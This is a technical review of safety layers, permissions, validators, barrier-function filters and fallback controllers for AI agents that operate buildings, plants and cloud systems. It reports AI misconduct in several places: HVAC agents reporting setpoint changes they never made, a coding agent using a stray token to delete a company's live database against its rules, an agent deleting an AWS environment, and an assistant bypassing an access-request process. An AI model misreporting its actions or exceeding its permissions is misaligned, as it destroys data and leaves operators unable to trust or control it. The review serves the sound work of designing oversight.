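Most evidence about language models that control buildings comes from simulations. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, classifies 15 papers as being about control, and 12 of them used only simulation. Joo and Kim's study, from October 2026, is unusual because it used a physical plant, built from commercial equipment, that serves a test chamber and that several research groups use daily.

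In eight of the 14 live runs, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber to between −24°C and −21°C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6°C, and any rise between 0.3°C and 0.9°C counted. The agents ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, or, in some of the dew-point runs, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but left them to learn from refusals which setpoint they could change and what its limits were.

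The safety layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands were for setpoints that the run did not permit: the chilled-water setpoint 11 times, the setpoint of the rotor that dries the air three times, and the fan setpoint once. Nine commands exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the permitted step. Two more commands never reached the safety layer because they were for a setpoint that the plant doesn't let software change.

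An agent that must discover the rules by trial will break some of them, and many of the refused commands may have been sensible, so the 41% refusal rate is not an error rate. The plant's own guidance advises changing the chilled-water setpoint together with the supply-air setpoint. Here, knowledge of the plant gave the agents more settings to try. In a separate test on recorded data, Joo and Kim had found that a written description of the plant helped agents avoid the most plausible misreading in 80.2% of trials, up from 60.5%. Better information improved the agents' judgement, but the safety layer was still needed.

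The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded, taking about an hour. Both failed runs began with the chamber still warm from daytime experiments. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours. In the other, it kept requesting changes after reaching the cumulative limit, and the test software ended the run after five refusals in a row.

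The agents' reports were much less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave a value it claimed to have read back from the controller. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

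Joo and Kim also had two language models check each of the agents' factual claims against the readings and tool results available at the time. When the agents ran on GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run were unsupported. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges, but the other judge's scores followed the same pattern from run to run. An operator who relied on the agents' messages would have been misled about the plant, while the safety layer's log recorded what had happened.

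Fourteen runs are too few to establish a success rate. With 12 successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 98% if the runs were independent, and runs on the same plant are unlikely to be fully independent. The results are also weak evidence about other plants. There is stronger support for the finding that setpoints changed only through the safety layer during the runs, because the path was built that way and its log can be checked. The rule giving recent human changes precedence never had to block a command, because no person changed a setting during any run. The agents also had no reason to try to get around the limits.

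*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a second example on real equipment, a machine that coats mirrors for X-rays. The machine's control software enforces the limits, and the agent has no safety logic of its own. Some rules, such as how fast the power may rise, are project policy that the machine does not enforce. The paper also reports that nobody has tested the limits against deliberate attempts to break them.

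### Least privilege and separate identities

Command limits govern how an agent uses a setting, while permissions determine which systems it can reach. The usual principle for permissions is least privilege, which the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. It holds that a program or user should have only the permissions that the task requires. This protection doesn't weaken as agents become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives. Companies have mostly assigned permissions by job role instead, because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time.

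Most systems are far from this ideal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates least privilege into several levels. The stock-ordering agent might have a tool for placing orders but none for changing a supplier's bank details. Within the ordering tool, limits apply to the amount and the recipient. The agent may need sales figures but not customers' names, and if it asks a second agent to compare prices, that agent doesn't need permission to buy anything. Narrow permissions can also block legitimate work, so the paper recommends measuring these false denials along with the attacks prevented.

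An agent also needs its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax distinguishes agents that do a job for the business from those that do a task for one person. The stock-ordering agent normally does a job for the business, so it would have its own account with permissions for that job. If a buyer asked it to place a special order, the request should carry both identities, and the agent should do only what both are permitted to do. If the agent's limit were 5,000 euros and the buyer's were 2,000, the order could not exceed 2,000. Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change to a computer system from permission to apply it, so that a person can review the change first.

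Lending the agent an administrator's login is quicker but risky, even when nobody attacks the system. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which an assistant was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the person in charge was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. With a shared administrator account, the log would show an ordinary action by an administrator but not who had asked for it.

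### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) failed after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, says that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for such changes.

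Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer (which shows customers their cloud spending) in one region, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It rejects the Financial Times' claim that a second event affected AWS.

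The two accounts differ mainly on whether the agent's autonomy mattered. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, since it called their involvement a coincidence. The newspaper's description of the permissions also fits Amazon's explanation.

Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same disruption with the same permissions. That is a good argument for least privilege, since denying an account permission to delete the environment protects it from both agents and engineers. But the agent's autonomy may still have mattered. If the Financial Times' report is right, the disruption required both permission to delete the environment and a decision to do so, and an engineer might hold that permission for years without deleting anything important.

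Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But even at the same error rate, an agent can pose a greater risk because it issues more commands. Suppose an engineer and an agent each make one destructive mistake in 100,000 commands. At 50 commands a day, the engineer makes one every 2,000 days. At 5,000 a day, the agent makes one every 20 days. It may therefore be too risky to give the agent some of the permissions the engineer has.

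In April 2026, AWS warned customers that developers' permissions often rely on human judgement as a safeguard, and that an agent that inherits them acts at machine speed without that judgement. It recommends separate, narrower roles for agents and rules that, for example, allow people but not agents to delete files. If agents need different permissions from people because they act differently, a permission error can also be an autonomy problem.

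Amazon gave a similar answer in March 2026, after another series of incidents. It said that only one had involved AI and that its systems had let an engineering team's error have too broad an impact. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor, but that this reference was later missing. Amazon has not published enough detail about the incidents for outsiders to determine what role AI played.

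### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

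To do so, it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete storage. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old, so customers were arriving at rental firms with bookings that were no longer in the system.

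The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. After the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken in a text that Crane calls a confession. That text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, for the same reason that the Korean agents' reports were unreliable. The deletion alone shows that the written rules did not limit the agent.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the broadest access available. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab says that some could be limited to a particular workspace, project or environment. He adds that the steps for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. A token confined to the staging environment would probably have protected the live data, though perhaps not the rest of staging.

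Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted volumes at once. Railway has since added the same delay there. It also kept separate off-site backups that the agent's token could not reach. By 27 April it had used them to recover the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

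### Where limits fail

An agent with a second route to the equipment can bypass even a well-designed safety layer. AWS warns of this risk for agents that can run terminal commands. Such an agent can send a command directly to the cloud service, and rules that apply only to the approved interface won't affect it. Restrictions on the account itself apply to both routes.

Inherited permissions weaken limits in a way that is harder to notice. An employee may have accumulated access over years, and an agent that uses the employee's account gets all of it. The agent may also keep that access after finishing its task. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a Delinea survey in which 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Delinea sells identity-security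 software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The fairly simple remedy is to make permissions expire when the task ends.

Harmful combinations are harder to prevent, because a limit on each setting can allow them. Suppose the cooling-plant agent could also slow the fans. Air enters the servers at 20°C and warms by 10°C inside them, and the equipment tolerates up to 33°C at the outlet. Supplying air 2°C warmer raises the outlet temperature to 32°C. Cutting the airflow by 20% instead makes the air warm by 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5°C, which raises the outlet temperature to 32.5°C. Each change is safe alone, but together they raise it to 34.5°C.

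Such combinations also cause harm in software. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, sequences of individually plausible actions caused harm in 21.0% of runs on average, with a range from 5.7% to 37.6% across models. A monitor can detect such sequences better if it keeps a running record of what the agent's actions add up to. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a monitor with this record detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, compared with 16 without it.

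Some violations don't show up in the record of any single run. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user has the same free slots in two different weeks, but has a confidential interview in one and an ordinary meeting in the other. If the assistant offers different slots because of the interview, it has leaked information, even though every slot it offers is free. Each week looks correct on its own, so a monitor that sees one run at a time must either miss the leak or raise false alarms about correct behaviour. Pandey and colleagues prove that a better model cannot change this. Most limits on equipment and spending avoid this problem because drift and overspending show up within one run. For combined settings such as air temperature and airflow, a validator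 can predict the joint effect before a command goes out.

Limits can also be too tight. In the Korean temperature task, each degree added to the supply-air setpoint warmed the chamber by only 0.15°C to 0.2°C. The cumulative limit of 3°C therefore allowed a rise of about 0.5°C, slightly less than the 0.6°C the agents had to aim for. They could still succeed because the target band began at 0.3°C.

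A tight limit can do harm in an emergency. Suppose a chiller fails while the server hall's setpoint is 23.5°C, and the agent needs to lower it to 20°C in steps of half a degree. The waiting time alone would spread the seven steps over an hour and a half, the hourly limit would extend that to three hours, and the cumulative limit would stop the agent at 20.5°C. Engineers can let the agent lower the setpoint faster than it raises it, as long as the air doesn't become so cold that water condenses on the equipment. They also need to decide in advance when the agent should hand over to a fallback controller.

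## Checking each proposed action before it takes effect

A validator accepts or rejects each proposed action based on the plant's current state, whereas a command limit treats every request for 23°C the same, even if a chiller has just failed. A validator could, for example, block the harmful combination of warmer supply air and slower fans.

In most designs, the agent proposes an action, and the validator accepts it or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the agent may try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If every attempt fails, the plant keeps running without a new command or a fallback controller takes over. A safety filter changes an unsafe command instead of returning it to the agent.

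| Validator | Inputs | Output | Computing cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rules | The action, its supporting evidence, the agent's authority, the plant's procedures | Accept, or reject and name the broken rule | Very low for the rules, higher for the agent, which must document its case | Accepts a well-documented action that has a bad physical effect |
| Digital twin | The action and the plant's current state | A predicted course for the plant, then accept or reject | High, with a simulation for every proposal | Predicts wrongly where the twin differs from the plant |
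| Language-model judge | The action, the agent's reasons, a description of the plant | Accept or reject, with an explanation | One more model call per proposal | Accepts a wrong action that comes with a plausible reason |
| Safety filter | The command, the measured state, equations for the plant | The nearest command that meets a safety condition | Very low | Allows an unsafe command when the equations or measurements are wrong |

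### Rules on evidence, authority and procedure

Rules written as ordinary code always give the same verdict on the same proposal. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, set out a detailed scheme of this kind for industrial plants. The agent submits an action record, which states the action, the diagnosis behind it, the evidence, the checks it has made, its confidence and how to reverse the action. The record must then pass five gates:

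- **T0:** The record is complete, and everything it refers to exists.
- **T1:** The evidence is available, recent and consistent with the state of the plant.
- **T2:** The record addresses the relevant hazard.
- **T3:** The agent has the authority for this action and has followed the procedure.
- **T4:** The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

T3 checks the agent's authority, which ranges from giving advice to acting within a predefined set of commands. Poor evidence can lower that authority during an incident, but the agent's claims cannot raise it.

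Suppose the stock-ordering agent proposes to buy 500 units because demand is rising. The rules check the sales records for that rise. If the specification requires a record less than a day old and the newest is three days old, the proposal fails at T1, however convincing the explanation is.

Misra and colleagues score a proposal only if it passes the gates, so strength in one area cannot make up for a failed gate. Admissibility (the subject of T3) has a weight of 0.20 in the score. A proposal with full marks for everything else and zero for admissibility would have a weighted average of 0.80, but it gets no score if it fails the gate. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid actions, so an agent with weak evidence or too little authority still has something correct to propose.

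The scheme also assesses the diagnosis separately from the action. An agent may correctly identify a cooling failure but skip a mandatory step in the response, or it may fail to find the cause but sensibly call an operator.

The first four gates don't predict what an action will do to the plant, and all five depend on engineers describing the plant and its procedures correctly. ADMITBench specifies how to check actions but provides no evidence of how well the checks work. It reports no results for any model, and its two plant descriptions come from the same project.

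### Simulating the action first

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular plant that stays matched to its current state. To check an action, software copies that state, applies the action to the copy and runs the simulation forward to see whether anything crosses a limit.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, explain when simulating a proposed action is worth the time. If the agent chooses between operating modes or routes through the pipework, rules can check whether a route exists and whether the right valves are open. These checks take almost no time, so the agent can have many attempts. If the agent chooses setpoints, a request can satisfy every rule and still be physically impossible. For example, the plant may be unable to reach the requested temperature because the cooling valve is already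 fully open. A simulation can detect this, but each run takes time, so the agent gets fewer attempts and needs specific feedback, such as which limit the request would break and by how much.

During a fault, the plant may cross a limit whatever the agent does. A validator that rejected every plan with a predicted shutdown would then reject even a plan that gave the operators another hour. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which compares validators on a simulated chemical plant, therefore uses a digital twin to simulate both the proposed plans and doing nothing over the next 30 minutes. The twin-based validator prefers a plan that fully restores normal operation. If no plan does, it can choose the best partial remedy, provided that this improves on doing nothing. It ranks plans that avoid a shutdown above those that only delay it, and prefers longer delays.

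An imperfect twin can still be useful. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately inaccurate one in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*. Roll-to-roll machines pass thin material over a series of rollers and have to keep it at the right tension. A language model proposed new controller settings, and software approved them only if a simulation showed that they respected the motors' limits, improved performance and still worked acceptably when the simulation's parameters varied.

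The simulation used a friction coefficient of 10 where the "real" machine had 15, and a distance between rollers of 1 metre where it had 1.2. After two rounds of changes, the typical tension error still fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a conventional controller. But the "real" machine was also a simulation, using the same equations with different numbers. A twin that omits a physical effect could be much less reliable. The study also measured how well the approved settings worked, which provides little evidence of how many harmful ones the check would catch.

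### A second language model as judge

A language-model judge is the easiest validator to set up, because it needs neither a simulation nor a rule for every case. It reads the proposed action and a description of the plant, then checks whether the action fits the suspected fault, moves the plant in the right direction and avoids protective limits.

A judge's weakness is that it assesses an account of the action and has no separate way to predict the effect. In one of Xia's tests of language-model agents on a production line, a conveyor failed to move forward. The correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the model ran the conveyor in reverse, with the explanation that this might clear a jam. Although the command was wrong, evaluators rated the reason 3 out of 5 for plausibility. A judge persuaded by the reason might let the command through.

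A judge can also make the same mistakes as the agent. Vyas and Mercangöz used the same model for both roles. In a side experiment on six difficult cases, agents given extra information about the plant still proposed, in several trials, sending more liquid back into a distillation column while the drum that supplied it was running empty. A second copy of the same model could easily approve that proposal. A different or stronger judge might do better, but the study did not test one.

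### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter takes the agent's command and returns the nearest command that satisfies a mathematical condition. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to build such a filter. Engineers choose a function h that measures the remaining distance to a limit. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.

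In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in its safe region if h never falls while the system is at the boundary. For a real valve, that may be too late to start closing. A control barrier function therefore restricts the system throughout the safe region by limiting how fast h may fall. In its simplest form the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Closer in, it must fall more slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all.

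Suppose an agent controls the net flow q into a tank, in cubic metres a minute. The tank has a base area of 10 square metres and a maximum level of 5 metres. The level is now 4.5 metres, and the engineers have set α to 0.1 per minute. The filter works out the largest permitted inflow as follows:

1. The distance to the limit is h = 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 metres.
2. An inflow of q raises the level by q ÷ 10 metres a minute, so h changes at a rate of −q ÷ 10.
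3. The condition becomes −q ÷ 10 ≥ −0.1 × 0.5.
4. Multiplying both sides by −10 reverses the inequality and gives q ≤ 0.5.

If the agent requests 2 cubic metres a minute, the filter cuts the flow to 0.5, but it would leave a request for 0.3 unchanged. Without the filter, an inflow of 2 would fill the tank in two and a half minutes. The filter reduces the permitted inflow as the tank fills, so the level approaches 5 metres but never reaches it. After ten minutes at the maximum permitted flow, the level is about 0.18 metres below 5 metres, and the agent may add only 0.18 cubic metres a minute.

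When the agent issues several commands at once, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where u is the list of commands. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, ran a filter on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The researchers, who work at Bosch, solved the problem in advance for 127 regions of possible conditions, so the device only had to find the right region and apply its formula. This took at most 28.04 microseconds. A filter can therefore keep up with controllers that are far too fast for a language model. In the architecture that Du and Chan recommend, everything the language model produces passes through a safety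 filter before it takes effect.

The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α at 0.1, the filter starts to cut a request for 2 cubic metres a minute once the level passes 3 metres. With α at 0.4, it would let the same request through until the level reached 4.5 metres and then have to cut it more sharply.

A computer also holds each command until its next calculation. Wabersich and colleagues therefore use a condition for separate time steps:

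h at the next step ≥ (1 − s) × h now,

where s is the share of the remaining distance that the system may use up in one step. If the tank's filter recalculates every five minutes, an inflow of 0.5 uses up half of the gap, so s is 0.5. If it recalculated only every 20 minutes, the same inflow would raise the level by a metre and overflow the tank.

### When the filter's assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on an accurate model. Suppose a leaking valve adds 0.1 cubic metres a minute that the equations leave out. If the agent keeps asking for as much inflow as possible, the level settles at 5.1 metres, where the leak cancels the net outflow of 0.1 that the filter requires. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier function drives a system back towards the safe region if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. Here this limits the overshoot to 10 centimetres, but the constant leak prevents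 a full return. Engineers who know how large the leak can get could allow for it by entering 4.9 metres as the limit. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses the effect of such model errors in general.

The filter also needs a correct measurement. A level sensor that reads 10 centimetres low would likewise let the tank fill to 5.1 metres.

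Finally, the equipment must be powerful enough to carry out the filter's command. Suppose rainwater enters the tank at 1 cubic metre a minute and the only pump can remove 0.3. The net inflow is then at least 0.7, so no command can satisfy the limit of 0.5 and the optimisation problem has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that engineers can use to find such conflicts in advance in systems described by linear equations.

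One remedy is to measure the distance to the limit that would remain after an emergency manoeuvre. If the inlet valve closes steadily over two minutes from a flow of 2 cubic metres a minute, another 2 cubic metres enter the tank and raise the level by 0.2 metres. At that flow, the filter has to treat a level of 4.8 metres as full.

According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the basic condition also requires that the agent's command directly affect the rate at which h changes. An agent that sets the inflow meets this requirement, but one that sets how fast the valve turns does not, because its command changes the inflow gradually and has no immediate effect on how fast the level rises. More elaborate barrier functions can handle such delays. But no filter can enforce a limit that engineers have not expressed as an equation, so the method is better suited to controlling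 tanks and motors than to choosing a supplier.

### Five set-ups on a simulated chemical plant

Vyas and Mercangöz compared the other three kinds of validator on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms and 11 automatic protective functions that the agent cannot override. When the monitoring software detects a fault, the agent may change setpoints or the production rate, start a standby pump, or use auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. It can combine up to three commands in a plan and has up to four attempts to get one accepted.

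The study covers 20 scenarios, ten with a single fault and ten with two or three. The faults include failed pumps, a leak, a stuck heater and a pressure sensor that reads too low. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop.

Four language models acted as the agent: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and the open-weight models Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Llama is the smallest of the three open-weight models, with about 3 billion parameters. Each model was tested with five validation set-ups. In the first, software checked only that the plant could carry out the command. The others added a judge, a digital twin, the rules in gates T0 to T3, or those rules plus a simulation at T4. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

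| Model | No validation | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With repeated decisions, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted once per fault, and again only if a pump failed or a new top-priority alarm sounded.

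In the paper's main result, validated agents using the three larger models cut the number of stops from 18 to between five and eight. Most of that improvement came from having an agent at all, since the same models had only seven stops each without validation in the runs with one decision per fault. Validation changed the result by at most two stops, and for Qwen3 8B the rules made the result slightly worse.

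Rules seem to have helped Llama far more, cutting its stops from 13 to seven. They probably helped more by getting the model to act than by blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without validation, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record and the feedback may have guided the model towards a usable command. The set-ups with rules also used a language model to plan the response, which may have contributed.

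The clearest benefit for a more capable model came with repeated decisions, where the twin and the rules each cut GPT-5 nano's plant stops from nine to five. An agent that acts more often has more chances to do harm. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid from the column was leaking, and the unvalidated agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The controller responded by drawing off more liquid, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes of simulated time, compared with about 46 without any agent. The twin selected a plan that reduced production and the demand for liquid from the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

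With the judge, GPT-5 nano had two more stops in the series with repeated decisions and one fewer in its other series, while Llama had two more. Each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once, so differences of one or two stops could be chance. The models are also small and well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. The results are a reason not to rely on a judge alone, but they don't show that every judge is harmful.

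The simulation also paused while the agent and validator worked. GPT-5 nano, making one decision per fault, took 8 seconds per decision on average without validation, 20 with a judge, 28 with rules and 118 with the twin. Mistral with the twin took 405 seconds. In the fastest scenario, an unattended plant stops about 414 seconds after the fault begins, and the monitoring software needs part of that time to detect the fault. On a running plant, Mistral's answer would probably have come too late.

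Money was less of a constraint. The rules raised GPT-5 nano's token use from 0.9 million to 4.8 million (tokens are the word fragments that models process), but its 100 runs with one decision per fault cost only $1.58 in total model fees.

### Four faults that no single action could fix

In four scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling. The condenser turns vapour from the top of the column back into liquid, so when it fails, pressure builds up and the drum below it starts to run dry. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a catalogue of single actions for each scenario, including using standby pumps, lowering production, applying emergency cooling, releasing pressure and changing temperature setpoints. None of these kept the plant within its limits, so the right response was to escalate to a person.

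The analysis didn't rule out combinations of actions. But if the agent can't prevent a stop in these four scenarios, no validator could have reduced the number of stops below four, and the set-ups with five stops were close to the best possible result. Most set-ups also failed in three scenarios with a leaking drum, which accounts for the seven stops that recur throughout the table. The 20 scenarios therefore left little room for a validator to improve a capable agent, and a different set of faults might show a larger benefit.

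The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its active faults. On a real plant, software would have to infer the faults from sensor readings, and the twin's equations would never match the plant perfectly. Yet with one decision per fault, even this ideal twin prevented only one stop across the four models.

Part of the explanation is that a validator can only choose among the plans it receives, so an accurate prediction doesn't help if the agent never proposes the right pump. The 30-minute horizon also limits what the validator can catch. When the reactor's hydrogen vent gradually becomes blocked, the unattended plant takes almost three hours to stop, so a plan can look harmless for half an hour and still fail later. The study never used an inaccurate twin, so it can't show how much of the benefit would remain on a real plant.

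### Trying again after a rejection

A rejection is more useful if the agent can learn from it. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested this with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, on a simulated set of mixing tanks and a simulated reactor. Software ran each proposal in a digital twin, checked the outcome against fixed rules and reported any problems to the agent. If the agent found no acceptable plan within the permitted attempts, a fallback took over.

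| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | 60 of 60 runs | 51 of 60 runs |
| Reactor | 28 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

Feedback corrected some errors but not others. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck near its closed position, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs after about two corrections on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four and failed every run in which it needed a correction. When a pump in the mixing tanks was wearing out, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything it should have but often started the worn pump too. It switched equipment on 184 times in those runs, and 71 of those were wrong. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can correct an occasional mistake but can't compensate for a model that repeatedly misunderstands the fault.

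A reactor run counted as failed when the agent found no acceptable plan, even though the fallback may have kept the reactor going. The reactor agents had an easier task than those in the acetone plant, because the researchers told them what the fault was. In the acetone plant, the rule-based diagnosis used for most runs put a true fault at the top of its list in only 14 of 20 scenarios. In both studies, the twin can test responses only to faults that engineers have modelled.

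### Accepting harmful actions and rejecting useful ones

A validator can err by accepting a harmful action (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a useful one (a false rejection). Stricter checks usually reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections. The right balance depends on how serious the consequences of each error are.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost if it is, and B the benefit if it isn't. Rejecting the action is better if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means

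p > B ÷ (B + H).

Suppose a routine setpoint change in the server hall would save 5 euros, while a harmful one would cost 995 euros. The validator should then reject any change with more than a 0.5% chance of harm, which is 5 ÷ (5 + 995). The hall keeps running normally after a rejection, so rejecting a routine change only forgoes the 5-euro saving.

Blocking an action during a fault can be expensive. Suppose the plant is about to stop, which would cost 20,000 euros. A good action would prevent the stop, and a bad one would bring it forward and add 1,000 euros in costs. The check should now block the action only if the probability that it is bad exceeds a threshold of 20,000 ÷ 21,000, or about 95%, so even an action that will probably fail is worth trying. This holds only if independent protective equipment prevents a bad action from doing anything worse than stopping the plant.

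The acetone plant results give some evidence of false rejections. Adding a simulation to the rules increased the number of stops for Llama and in both GPT-5 nano series, possibly because the simulation gate rejects any plan predicted to cross a protective limit, even if doing nothing would cross it sooner. The digital-twin set-up avoids this by allowing partial remedies. In the runs with repeated decisions, it accepted the agent's first plan as a full recovery only 3% of the time, so without partial remedies it might often have left the plant with no help.

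The rules also let some bad proposals through. Vyas and Mercangöz tested them with a program that deliberately submitted an inadmissible action in each of the 20 scenarios. The rules blocked 12 of these actions and allowed the other eight. Of those blocked, four tried to bypass a protective function, six lacked the required evidence and two skipped steps in a procedure.

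## Fallback controllers and independent safety systems

When a validator rejects every proposal, the plant keeps running on its last accepted command. That may be harmless on an ordinary night but dangerous just after a chiller has failed. A simpler, well-understood fallback controller therefore has to be ready to take over when the agent stops or when people or software flag it as unreliable. Plants that could injure people also have separate protective equipment, which shuts the process down if both the agent and the fallback controller fail.

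### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known way to combine an agent with a fallback is the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. If engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one, they can still use the fast program as long as a small, proven program checks whether its output is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the data instead, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

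In a plant, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the fallback could still recover if the plant carried the command out. If it could, the agent gets the benefit of the doubt. The arrangement has three parts:

- a capable but unproven controller, here the agent
- a fallback controller that engineers have proved can keep the plant safe, starting from a known range of conditions
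- switching logic that transfers control while the plant is still within that range.

Only the fallback and the switching logic need proof, though engineers must also show that a fault in the agent can't corrupt them and that they always run on time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. A company can replace the agent with a newer model without repeating the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the agent. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* warns, however, that this arrangement is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

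Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. An agent in a Simplex arrangement faces the same restriction, so a weak fallback limits what even an excellent agent can do.

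The unproven controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

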